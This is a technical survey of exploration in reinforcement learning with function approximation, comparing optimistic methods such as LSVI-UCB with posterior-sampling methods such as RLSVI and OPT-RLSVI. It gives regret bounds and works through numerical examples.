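# Optimism and posterior sampling in reinforcement learning with general function approximation

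## The learning problem and two ways to explore

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an algorithm, the learner, can learn to act well in an environment whose workings it does not know in advance. The learner observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It finds out what an action does only by taking it, so it must sometimes try actions that look worse than the best one known so far. The problem of exploration is deciding when to try such actions and which ones to try.

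Two families of methods dominate the theory. An optimistic learner keeps every hypothesis about the environment that is plausible given past data, and acts on the one that predicts the most reward. A posterior-sampling learner maintains a probability distribution over hypotheses, draws one at random from it, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. William Thompson proposed posterior sampling in 1933 for clinical trials, and many authors still call it Thompson sampling. In reinforcement learning, though, almost every algorithm with a polynomial bound on its data needs was still optimistic when *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) gave one of the first guarantees for a method that does not rely on optimism.

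### Episodes, values and greedy policies

The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process. Each episode lasts $H$ steps and begins in a fixed state $s_1$. At step $h$, the learner is in state $s_h$ and takes action $a_h$. The environment then returns a random reward $r_h$ and draws the next state $s_{h+1}$ from a distribution $P_h(\cdot \mid s_h, a_h)$. "Markov" means that this distribution depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. The learner plays $T$ episodes. Fixing the starting state loses no generality. Dann, Mohri and colleagues point out in *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that a dummy first state and one extra step reproduce a random start.

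A policy $\pi$ is a rule that selects an action for each state and step. Its Q-function $Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from step $h$ to the end of the episode if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Its value $V_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the same quantity when $\pi$ also picks the action at step $h$. The functions $Q_h^{\star}$ and $V_h^{\star}$ give the highest values any policy can achieve.

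The Bellman operator ties one step to the next. It turns a function $g$ of next-step states and actions into a function of current ones, by adding the immediate reward to the best value that $g$ assigns at the next state:

$$(\mathcal{T}_h g)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_h + \max_{a'} g(s_{h+1},a') \,\middle|\, s_h = s,\ a_h = a \right].$$

The optimal Q-function satisfies $Q_h^{\star} = \mathcal{T}_h Q_{h+1}^{\star}$, with $Q_{H+1}^{\star} = 0$. A learner that knew the rewards and transitions could therefore compute $Q^{\star}$ backwards from the last step and act optimally by following its greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state. Any candidate function $f = (f_1, \dots, f_H)$ likewise has a greedy policy $\pi_f$.

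When $H = 1$, the model reduces to the contextual bandit. The state is a context (such as a patient's history), the action is a choice made in that context (such as a treatment), and the round ends with the reward. If there is also only one state, the model reduces to the multi-armed bandit.

Random exploration can become far less efficient as episodes get longer. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) illustrates this with a "combination lock", a chain of states in which one action moves forward, the other ends the episode, and the only reward lies at the far end. A learner that picks between the two actions at random collects the reward with probability $2^{-H}$, about once in a million episodes when $H = 20$. In a bandit, mixing random actions into a greedy strategy gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, while better methods achieve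 $\sqrt{T}$. In the lock, the same strategy needs a number of episodes exponential in $H$ to find the reward.

Regret bounds use one of two reward scales. Foster and Rakhlin assume the rewards in an episode sum to at most 1, while Dann and colleagues bound each step's expected reward by 1, so the expected total over an $H$-step episode can reach $H$. The same algorithm's regret looks $H$ times larger on the per-step scale.

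### Why the learner needs a function class

When states and actions are few, the learner can keep a separate estimate for each state-action pair. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, call this the tabular regime and contrast it with function approximation, which large or continuous state spaces require because the lower bound on tabular regret grows with the number of states. When the total reward in an episode is at most 1, Foster and Rakhlin give the optimal tabular regret as order $\sqrt{HSAT}$, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. If the state is a camera image, $S$ is so large that the bound is useless. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, note that the learner might never see the same context twice.

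The learner starts with a class $\mathcal{F} = \mathcal{F}_1 \times \dots \times \mathcal{F}_H$ of candidate Q-functions, or with a class of candidate models of the rewards and transitions. The class might consist of linear functions of some features, or of all the functions a neural network can represent with different weights. General function approximation means that the class is given and need not be tabular or linear. We hope for a regret bound that depends on $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ and not on the number of states.

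In ordinary supervised learning with $n$ independent samples and a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the true regression function, the best-fitting member has expected squared error of order $\log|\mathcal{F}|/n$, regardless of the number of distinct inputs. This result applies to new inputs from the same distribution as the old ones. Xiong (2022), in *An Introduction to Eluder Coefficient*, stresses that reinforcement learning breaks this condition because each new policy visits its own distribution of states, so a function that fits the earlier episodes well may be badly wrong on the next one.

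### Three kinds of guarantee

The regret after $T$ episodes is the total reward lost against the optimal policy:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( V_1^{\star}(s_1) - V_1^{\pi_t}(s_1) \right),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy of episode $t$. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to $T$. Regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ means that the average loss per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

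A worst-case, or frequentist, bound holds for every fixed environment in the class. A Bayesian bound holds on average over environments drawn from the prior that the learner uses. Every worst-case bound on expected regret is also a Bayesian one, since an average cannot exceed the maximum. A Bayesian bound gives a weaker guarantee for individual environments. Regret is never negative, so an environment with prior probability $p$ has regret at most $1/p$ times the Bayesian regret. Osband and colleagues note that their Bayesian bound carries over in this way to any environment with positive prior probability. With a million equally likely hypotheses, however, the factor is a million, and the bound is almost uninformative until $T$ is enormous.

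Foster and Rakhlin show that, under technical conditions, the best achievable worst-case regret equals the best achievable Bayesian regret under the least favourable prior. This result compares the best algorithm for each criterion, so it does not imply that posterior sampling with a convenient prior does well in the worst case.

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee concerns the policy that the learner outputs. Given a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the policy's value must be within $\varepsilon$ of optimal with probability at least $1-\delta$. The learner's sample complexity is the number of episodes this takes, and the reward lost during those episodes does not count. Regret bounds convert well into such guarantees. If regret is at most $\sqrt{CT}$ for some constant $C$, then a policy picked uniformly from the $T$ that the learner played falls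 short of optimal by at most $\sqrt{C/T}$ on average, so about $C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes bring the average shortfall down to $\varepsilon$. The simplest conversion in the other direction gives a weaker bound. A learner that uses $C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to find an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy, and then follows it, can have regret $C/\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon T$, which is of order $T^{2/3}$ even with the best choice of $\varepsilon$.

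### Realizability and completeness

Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the true function, so $Q_h^{\star} \in \mathcal{F}_h$ at every step, or, for a class of models, that it contains the true model. In a bandit with two actions whose mean rewards are $(0.4, 0.6)$, the class $\{(0.9, 0.2), (0.4, 0.6)\}$ is realizable, but $\{(0.9, 0.2), (0.4, 0.7)\}$ is not, even though its second member would lead the learner to the right action. Model realizability is the strongest version, because the true model determines $Q^{\star}$, which determines an optimal policy.

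Completeness requires more than realizability. The Bellman operator must map every candidate for step $h+1$, including the wrong ones, into the class for step $h$. Suppose a learner goes left or right in the first step, for no reward. In the second step it has a single action, which gives a reward of 0.5 on the left and 1 on the right. Both $Q_1^{\star}$ and $Q_2^{\star}$ are then $(0.5, 1)$, with the value for left listed first. Let $\mathcal{F}_1$ contain only $(0.5, 1)$, and let $\mathcal{F}_2$ contain $(0.5, 1)$ and the mistaken $(0.8, 0.3)$. This class is realizable but not complete, because the Bellman operator maps the mistaken function to $(0.8, 0.3)$ at step 1, and $\mathcal{F}_1$ does not contain that function.

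Adding functions to a class preserves realizability but can break completeness. In the example, removing the mistaken function from $\mathcal{F}_2$ makes the class complete again. A practitioner who moves to a bigger neural network to be safe about realizability may therefore lose completeness. When $H = 1$, the two conditions are equivalent, because the only function to update is the constant zero after the last step, and its Bellman update is the true mean reward.

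Completeness is a fragile assumption, but it helps with the double-sampling problem: the learner observes only single noisy samples of $\mathcal{T}_h f_{h+1}$, and the noise inflates any squared error computed from them. Completeness guarantees that the class contains $\mathcal{T}_h f_{h+1}$, so the learner can use functions in the class to estimate how much of the error comes from noise.

Realizability, the assumption that the class contains the true model, is not enough to make learning feasible. Foster and Rakhlin present a lower bound, due to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, for a realizable class of only $S$ models with $S$ states and two actions. Although $\log S$ is small, every algorithm has worst-case regret of order at least $\sqrt{\min\{S, 2^H\}\,T}$, up to the trivial maximum of $T$. Guarantees therefore need a further condition relating the environment to the class.

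### Splitting the regret of one episode

Optimistic and posterior-sampling methods share a starting point, an exact formula for the regret of one greedy policy. For a candidate $f$, with $f_{H+1} = 0$, define the Bellman error at step $h$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_h(f; s, a) = f_h(s,a) - (\mathcal{T}_h f_{h+1})(s,a).$$

It measures how far the candidate is from agreeing with itself one step later. The true $Q^{\star}$ has Bellman error zero everywhere.

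Now let the learner follow $\pi_f$, and write $f_h(s)$ for $\max_a f_h(s,a)$. The greedy action attains this maximum, so $f_h(s_h,a_h) = f_h(s_h)$ all along the path. The Bellman update at $(s_h, a_h)$ is the expectation of $r_h + f_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$. Summing over the steps gives

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\left[\mathcal{E}_h(f; s_h, a_h)\right] = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\left[ f_h(s_h) - r_h - f_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) \right] = f_1(s_1) - V_1^{\pi_f}(s_1).$$

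Each intermediate $f_h(s_h)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What survives is the candidate's prediction at the start minus the reward that its policy really earns. Rearranging, and adding $V_1^{\star}(s_1)$ to both sides, yields the regret:

$$V_1^{\star}(s_1) - V_1^{\pi_f}(s_1) = \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\left[\mathcal{E}_h(f; s_h, a_h)\right]}_{\text{Bellman errors on its own path}} - \underbrace{\left( f_1(s_1) - V_1^{\star}(s_1) \right)}_{\text{initial gap}}.$$

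We can check this on the left-right example. Suppose the candidate is $(0.8, 0.3)$ at both steps. Its greedy policy goes left and earns 0.5, while the optimal policy earns 1, so the regret is 0.5. The Bellman error is $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$ at step 1 and $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$ at step 2. The initial gap is $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$, and subtracting it from the total Bellman error gives the regret, $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$. The policy takes the wrong action at step 1, but the Bellman error is nonzero only at step 2, where the candidate overestimates the reward.

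Jiang and colleagues emphasise that the telescoping sum is an equality. Many earlier results were inequalities that took the largest error over all states, which is hopeless when most states are never visited. Here the errors count only on the path of $\pi_f$, the very path the learner is about to follow, so the episode produces data exactly where the errors matter. (When one candidate's data serve to test another, authors must also choose whose action enters the average, which separates Q-type from V-type errors.)

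The initial gap is harder to handle because it contains the unknown $V_1^{\star}$. Xiong bounds the shortfall $V_1^{\star}(s_1) - f_1(s_1)$ by the negated sum of the candidate's Bellman errors along the path of the optimal policy. The learner may never have followed that path, so its data may contain no information about those errors. An exploration method therefore has to handle the gap in one of three other ways.

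With high probability, optimism keeps this term from increasing the regret bound. A well-built confidence set contains $Q^{\star}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. When it does, the candidate in the set with the largest initial value has $f_1(s_1) \ge V_1^{\star}(s_1)$. The formula then subtracts a nonnegative number, so the regret is at most the sum of Bellman errors. Foster and Rakhlin observe that the argument needs optimism only at the first step, though many algorithms get it there by overestimating the values at every step.

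Plain posterior sampling makes the initial gap zero on average under the prior. Osband and colleagues observe that, given the data so far, the true environment and the sampled one have the same distribution, because the sample comes from the exact posterior. The optimal values of the two environments therefore have the same expectation in every episode, without any confidence set in the algorithm. This argument depends on the environment coming from the learner's prior, and it does not rule out sampled values that are too low episode after episode in one fixed environment.

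The remaining option is to change the posterior. In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang (2021) adds a feel-good term, a factor that gives more weight to hypotheses with a high predicted optimal value. The modified posterior therefore offsets the gap even when the environment is fixed.

### An example with three candidates

A problem with one step, one state and two actions, whose true mean rewards are $(0.4, 0.6)$, illustrates the difference. The learner considers three candidates for these rewards: $A = (0.9, 0.2)$, $B = (0.4, 0.8)$ and $C = (0.4, 0.6)$. $C$ is true, so the class is realizable and the optimal value is 0.6. With one step, an action's Bellman error is its predicted reward minus its true mean reward.

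| Candidate | Greedy action | Predicted value | Bellman error on that action | Initial gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A = (0.9, 0.2)$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| $B = (0.4, 0.8)$ | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| $C = (0.4, 0.6)$ | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first round there are no data, so an optimist regards all three candidates as plausible. It picks $A$, whose predicted value of 0.9 is the highest, and takes action 1, incurring an expected regret of 0.2. Action 1 has mean reward 0.4, but $A$ predicts 0.9, so a few such rounds will discredit $A$. They cannot separate $B$ from $C$, because both predict the same reward for action 1. Acting on a wrong hypothesis does not always cause regret. For example, $B$ overestimates the reward of action 2 by 0.2, but action 2 is still the right choice.

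In this environment, a posterior sampler with a uniform prior has a better first round than an optimistic algorithm. It draws each candidate with probability 1/3, so it takes action 1 with probability 1/3 and action 2 with probability 2/3, for an expected regret of about 0.067. Action 2 is also more informative, because the candidates predict rewards of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6 for it.

The sampler's average initial gap here is $0.767 - 0.6$, or about $+0.167$. It would be about $-0.033$ if $B$ were true and about $-0.133$ if $A$ were true, so the gap averages to zero only when the true model is also drawn from the prior. The most worrying case is when $A$ is true, because two draws in three then predict less than the available 0.9 and lead the sampler to choose action 2, which gives a reward of 0.2. Its expected regret in the first round is then about 0.47, while the optimist would take action 1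 and have no regret. Averaged over the three possible truths, the first-round regret is 0.2 for the optimist and about 0.22 for the sampler.

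## Least-squares value iteration with bonuses or with random noise

A learner with three candidate functions can test each one against the data. A linear class contains infinitely many, but least-squares regression summarizes the evidence about them in the best-fitting weights and a matrix that records how much data the learner has in each direction. Optimism and posterior sampling can both start from this regression. An optimistic learner uses the matrix to compute a bonus for poorly explored actions, while a randomized learner uses it to set the size and shape of random noise.

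### Linear Markov decision processes

In a linear Markov decision process, or linear MDP, the learner knows a feature map $\phi$ that assigns each state-action pair a vector in $\mathbb{R}^d$ of length at most 1. At each step $h$ there are an unknown vector $\theta_h$ and $d$ unknown signed measures, collected in $\mu_h$, such that

$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \mu_h(s'), \qquad \mathbb{E}[r_h \mid s,a] = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta_h.$$

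The tabular case fits this definition with $d = SA$ and one coordinate per state-action pair. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gave the first algorithm for linear MDPs that has polynomial running time and sample complexity without needing a simulator that lets the learner sample any state.

The definition makes every Bellman update linear. For any function $g$ of next-step states and actions,

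$$(\mathcal{T}_h g)(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \left( \theta_h + \int \max_{a'} g(s',a')\, d\mu_h(s') \right).$$

This holds even when $g$ is not linear in the features, so linear functions with suitably bounded weights satisfy completeness as well as realizability. The learner needs to estimate only the $d$ numbers in the bracket for each function $g$ that comes up, rather than $\mu_h$ itself, which can have infinitely many free parameters.

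The assumption is strong. Jin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if the Bellman update for every policy maps linear functions to linear functions, then the transitions must be linear in $\phi$. If transitions and rewards are only within $\zeta$ of linear, their algorithm's regret bound grows by order $\zeta d H^2 T$. Regret cannot exceed $HT$ when each reward is at most 1, so the bound is informative only if $\zeta$ is well below $1/(dH)$. With 100 features and 10 steps, the error must be well below 0.1%.

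### The backward pass

Before episode $t$, least-squares value iteration works backwards from step $H$, with $Q_{H+1} = 0$. Write $\phi_h^i$ for the features that the learner visited at step $h$ of an earlier episode $i$. At each step the algorithm computes

$$\Lambda_h = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \phi_h^i (\phi_h^i)^\top, \qquad y_h^i = r_h^i + \max_{a} Q_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i, a), \qquad \hat{w}_h = \Lambda_h^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \phi_h^i\, y_h^i.$$

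The target $y_h^i$ is a single noisy sample of the Bellman update of $Q_{h+1}$. The weights $\hat{w}_h$ minimise the squared error on these targets plus a penalty $\lambda \|w\|^2$, which is ridge regression. The matrix $\Lambda_h$ is the regularised covariance matrix of the features (without dividing by the number of samples), and it yields a measure of uncertainty for each state and action:

$$u_h(s,a) = \sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1} \phi(s,a)}.$$

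In the tabular case, $u_h(s,a) = 1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$ after $N$ visits to $(s,a)$. In general, $1/u_h^2$ acts as an effective number of samples in the direction $\phi(s,a)$, and visits to other states contribute to it.

Acting greedily on $\hat{w}_h$ would not explore. LSVI-UCB, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, adds a bonus proportional to the uncertainty and caps the result at $H$:

$$Q_h(s,a) = \min\left\{ \hat{w}_h^\top \phi(s,a) + \beta\, u_h(s,a),\; H \right\}.$$

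Randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), which Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014), in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, proposed, perturbs the weights:

$$\tilde{w}_h = \hat{w}_h + \xi_h, \quad \xi_h \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 \Lambda_h^{-1}), \qquad Q_h(s,a) = \tilde{w}_h^\top \phi(s,a).$$

For a fixed state and action, the noise in the predicted value has standard deviation $\sigma u_h(s,a)$, so $u_h(s,a)$ scales both the bonus and the noise. In both methods, the altered $Q_h$ enters the targets for step $h-1$, so a poorly explored state late in the episode can attract the learner from the first step.

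An implementation can also add independent Gaussian noise to each target and refit, which is how Belomestny and colleagues present RLSVI. If it also adds matching noise to the penalty term, the refitted weights have exactly the distribution above. When $H = 1$, this distribution is also the exact posterior under a Gaussian prior and Gaussian reward noise of variance $\sigma^2$, so RLSVI is Thompson sampling. With longer episodes, it only approximates a posterior, because the targets at step $h$ contain the random draw from step $h+1$. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) accordingly describes the aim as sampling statistically plausible value functions.

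### One update with numbers

Take $d = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$. At step $h$ the learner has visited the feature vector $(1, 0)$ eight times and $(0, 1)$ three times. Each visit supplies one target. For example, a reward of 0.2 followed by a state whose best estimated value is 0.5 gives a target of 0.7. Suppose the eight targets add up to 5.4 and the three to 0.8. Then

$$\Lambda_h = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{w}_h = \left( \frac{5.4}{9}, \frac{0.8}{4} \right) = (0.6,\ 0.2).$$

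In some state, the learner must choose between a familiar action with features $(1, 0)$ and an action it has never taken, with features $(0.6, 0.8)$. The regression still predicts a value for the new action, $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.52$. The uncertainties are $\sqrt{1/9} \approx 0.333$ for the familiar action and $\sqrt{0.36/9 + 0.64/4} \approx 0.447$ for the new one. The table compares the choices with $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$.

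| Method | Familiar action | New action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights only | 0.600 | 0.520 | Familiar |
| Bonus | 0.933 | 0.967 | New |
| Noise, draw $\xi_h = (-0.2,\ 0.4)$ | 0.400 | 0.720 | New |
| Noise, draw $\xi_h = (0.2,\ -0.4)$ | 0.800 | 0.320 | Familiar |

The bonus makes the learner try the new action whenever $\beta$ exceeds about 0.70. The noise makes it do so in about 42% of draws. The bonus method passes a value of 0.967 for this state back to step $h-1$, while the randomized method passes back 0.72 or 0.80 in the two draws shown. (We chose $\beta = 1$ for legibility; the theory requires a much larger value, of order $dH$.)

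If the learner takes the new action, the covariance matrix gains the term $\phi\phi^\top$. Its determinant rises from 36 to 43.2, a factor of $1.2 = 1 + 0.447^2$. The uncertainty of the new action falls from 0.447 to 0.408.

### How often the bonus can be large

Jin and colleagues show that, with high probability, the fitted value $\hat{w}_h^\top\phi(s,a)$ is within $\beta u_h(s,a)$ of the Bellman update $(\mathcal{T}_h Q_{h+1})(s,a)$ for all $s$, $a$ and $h$. Optimism follows by induction backward from the last step. If $Q_{h+1}$ is at least $Q_{h+1}^\star$, then its Bellman update is at least $Q_h^\star$, and the bonus makes up for any underestimate of that update. Capping the estimate at $H$ preserves optimism because no true value exceeds $H$.

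The same inequality bounds the Bellman error of $Q_h$ by $2\beta u_h(s,a)$. By the regret formula of the previous section, an optimistic learner's regret in one episode is therefore at most $2\beta$ times the expected sum of the uncertainties along its path. We still need to show that the learner cannot keep visiting uncertain directions.

The elliptical-potential argument shows this by tracking a determinant. Fix a step, and let $\Lambda_t$ be the covariance matrix before episode $t$, $\phi_t$ the features that the learner visits in that episode, and $u_t^2 = \phi_t^\top \Lambda_t^{-1} \phi_t$. As in the numerical example, each visit multiplies the determinant by a known factor:

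$$\det \Lambda_{t+1} = \det\left(\Lambda_t + \phi_t\phi_t^\top\right) = (1 + u_t^2)\, \det \Lambda_t.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and features of length at most 1, $u_t^2$ never exceeds 1, and on that range $x \le 2\log(1+x)$. Summing over episodes gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t^2 \;\le\; 2 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log(1+u_t^2) \;=\; 2 \log \frac{\det \Lambda_{T+1}}{\det \Lambda_1} \;\le\; 2d \log(1+T).$$

The last inequality holds because $\Lambda_{T+1}$ has $d$ eigenvalues, each at most $1+T$. Geometrically, the plausible weights form an ellipsoid whose volume shrinks by a fixed proportion whenever the learner visits an uncertain direction. With $d = 10$ and a million episodes, the right-hand side is about 276, so $u_t$ can exceed 0.5 in at most about 1,100 episodes.

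By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the $u_t$ themselves is at most $\sqrt{2dT\log(1+T)}$. Adding up $H$ steps and multiplying by $\beta$, which is of order $dH$, gives the regret of LSVI-UCB. Leaving out logarithmic factors, as in all the rates below, it is of order

$$dH \cdot H \cdot \sqrt{dT} = d^{1.5} H^2 \sqrt{T}.$$

Jin and colleagues write the same rate as $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ because their $T$ counts steps, and each episode has $H$ steps. Neither the number of states nor the number of actions appears in the rate.

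### Removing the extra factors from the bonus method

If the targets came from a value function fixed in advance, a $\beta$ of order $H\sqrt{d}$ would be enough. But LSVI-UCB fits $Q_{h+1}$ to the same episodes it then uses at step $h$, so the errors in the targets need not average to zero. Jin and colleagues therefore prove a bound that holds simultaneously for all value functions the algorithm could produce. Such a function depends on $d$ weights and a $d \times d$ matrix inside the bonus. A fine grid over these parameters has about $e^{d^2}$ points, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, which raises $\beta$ from $H\sqrt{d}$ to $H\sqrt{d^2} = dH$.

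LSVI-UCB++, by He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, removes this factor of $\sqrt{d}$ and another of $\sqrt{H}$. Its regret is of order

$$d H^{1.5}\sqrt{T} + d^7H^8,$$

and the leading term matches a lower bound by Zhou and colleagues. To save $\sqrt{d}$, the analysis splits the estimated value function into $V_{h+1}^\star$ and the remaining overestimate. The optimal value function is the same in every episode, so its part of the error needs no grid. The overestimate does, but it becomes small as data accumulate. To save $\sqrt{H}$, the algorithm gives each past target a weight inversely proportional to its estimated variance. A single step's value can have variance $H^2$, yet the variances along a whole episode also add up to only order $H^2$.

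These variance estimates must stay valid in later episodes, so He and colleagues keep the optimistic values from rising by taking the minimum of each new estimate and the previous one. A minimum over $T$ functions would again need an enormous grid. The algorithm therefore recomputes its values only when the determinant of some covariance matrix has doubled, which by the elliptical-potential argument happens at most about $dH\log T$ times. Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, had reached the same rate through a flawed construction, and later repaired the result by using this "rare switching" instead.

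The term $d^7H^8$ matters in practice. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with $d = H = 10$ it equals $10^{15}$, so the bound is no better than the trivial $HT$ until about $10^{14}$ episodes. The older bound for LSVI-UCB improves on $HT$ after about $10^5$ episodes, and the new bound becomes smaller than the older one only after about $10^{23}$. The result settles the best asymptotic rate for linear MDPs, but it is a poor guide to which algorithm to run. The rate is also not optimal for every subclass. In a tabular problem, where $d = SA$, it is $\sqrt{SA}$ times larger than the best tabular rate.

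Later work refines the analysis for easier problems. The gap of an action is the value lost by taking it and acting optimally afterwards. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) improves the dependence on $H$ in gap-dependent regret bounds for LSVI-UCB++. Its proof counts regret from the first step where the learner takes an action with a positive gap, because earlier steps cause none.

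### Why the noise needs inflating

With high probability, a bonus makes the value estimates optimistic in every episode. Random noise makes them optimistic only some of the time, and the worst-case proofs require this to happen with constant probability. Otherwise the learner might never collect the data that would correct an underestimate of the best action.

In a linear bandit, which is the one-step case, with reward noise of constant size, the fitted weights may underestimate the optimal action's value by as much as $\beta u$, where $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt{d}$ and $u$ is that action's uncertainty. The Bayesian posterior for this value has a standard deviation of only order $u$. If the underestimate is as large as the confidence bound allows, a posterior draw must land about $\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations above its mean to be optimistic. For $d = 25$, that happens about once in 3.5 million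 draws. Raising the standard deviation to $\beta u$ reduces the required distance to one standard deviation, and a draw lands at least that far above its mean with probability $\Phi(-1) \approx 0.16$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. In the numerical example above, this is the probability that a draw with $\sigma = 1$ raises the new action's value to at least the 0.967 that the bonus assigns it.

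Larger noise also produces larger errors. The learner chooses its action after the draw, so it may pick the direction in which the noise is greatest. A Gaussian vector with $d$ coordinates is about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as its typical component in any fixed direction. Noise of scale $\beta$ can therefore inflate the chosen action's value by up to order $\beta\sqrt{d}\,u$, while a bonus inflates it by $\beta u$. *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited* (Abeille and Lazaric, 2016) describes linear Thompson sampling as a randomized algorithm designed to have a fixed probability of optimism, which adds a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ to the regret. Its regret bound is $d^{1.5}\sqrt{T}$, compared with $d\sqrt{T}$ for the bonus method.

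Zanette, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2019), in *Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration*, extended the argument to $H$ steps, and obtained the first worst-case regret bound for randomized exploration with function approximation. They follow the optimal policy through the episode. At each step, the error from estimation can lower the value by up to $\beta u_h^\star$, where $\beta$ is again of order $dH$ and $u_h^\star$ is the uncertainty of the optimal policy's average features. The injected noise adds an independent Gaussian term with standard deviation $\sigma u_h^\star$. The total is a random walk with a downward drift, and

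$$\text{drift} \le \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} u_h^\star \le \beta\sqrt{H} \left( \sum_{h=1}^{H} (u_h^\star)^2 \right)^{1/2}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sigma \left( \sum_{h=1}^{H} (u_h^\star)^2 \right)^{1/2}.$$

Setting $\sigma = \beta\sqrt{H}$ makes the standard deviation at least as large as the drift, so the initial value is optimistic with probability at least $\Phi(-1)$. The noise in the direction the learner chooses can then reach order $\sigma\sqrt{d} = (dH)^{1.5}$ times the uncertainty, compared with $dH$ for LSVI-UCB. Inflating the noise therefore increases the leading term of the regret by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$, to $d^2H^{2.5}\sqrt{T}$.

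In the pessimistic episodes, the initial gap has the wrong sign to be dropped from the regret bound. Zanette and colleagues bound the shortfall by comparing the current draw with a fresh, independent one. Conditional on being optimistic, the fresh draw has an expected value of at least $V_1^\star$. The shortfall is therefore at most the spread between plausible draws, divided by the probability of optimism. That spread shrinks as data accumulate, so the lack of optimism in these episodes increases the regret bound only by a constant factor of about $1/0.16 \approx 6$.

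The algorithm, OPT-RLSVI, also differs from plain RLSVI in how it controls extrapolated values, which can become very large or small. It assigns the highest possible value, $H-h+1$, to directions with high uncertainty, and interpolates smoothly to the randomized linear prediction as uncertainty falls. The usual remedy, capping the values, would remove some of the upward noise and could make optimism too rare. The elliptical-potential bound limits how often the learner enters high-uncertainty directions, and these visits add the lower-order term $d^4H^5$ to the regret.

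### Rates and running times

All rates in the table use rewards of at most 1 per step. The running times are for a finite set of $A$ actions.

| Algorithm | Exploration | Regret over $T$ episodes | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | Bonus | $d^{1.5}H^2\sqrt{T}$ | $d^2AHT^2$ |
| LSVI-UCB++ | Bonus, variance-weighted regression | $dH^{1.5}\sqrt{T} + d^7H^8$ | $d^4AH^3T$ |
| OPT-RLSVI | Inflated Gaussian noise | $d^2H^{2.5}\sqrt{T} + d^4H^5$ | $d^2AHT^2$ |
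| LSVI-ASE | Approximate sampling with a feel-good term | $dH^2\sqrt{T}$, in expectation | $\kappa^{1.5}H^2T^2/\sqrt{d}$ gradient evaluations |

LSVI-UCB and OPT-RLSVI take time quadratic in $T$ because each episode changes $Q_{h+1}$, which requires recomputing the targets for all past data. LSVI-UCB++ avoids most of this work through rare switching, so it is faster once $T$ exceeds about $d^2H^2$.

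LSVI-PHE, a randomized method from *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2021), matches the rate of LSVI-UCB by optimistic sampling, which means drawing several perturbed fits and using the highest value. LSVI-ASE, from *More Efficient Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Sampling* (Ishfaq, Tan and colleagues, 2024), has the best rate of the randomized methods here. It reduces the dependence on dimension to $d$, which conditional posterior sampling had already done with an intractable sampler, and is within a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ of the lower bound. It adds Zhang's feel-good term to the posterior and samples by Langevin Monte Carlo (gradient steps with added noise). The table lists the running time of the faster of its two samplers, where $\kappa$ bounds how unevenly curved the regression loss is.

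### Whether randomization has to cost more

The loss of $\sqrt{d}$ comes from perturbing the weight vector, not from randomness itself. Vaswani and colleagues randomized the size of the bonus instead and kept the $d\sqrt{T}$ rate, as Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári (2026) note in *Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations*. Perturbing the weights does simplify the computation, because after the draw the learner only has to maximise a linear function of the features. With a bonus, it must maximise a linear function plus an ellipsoidal norm, which can be computationally demanding when the action set is large or continuous.

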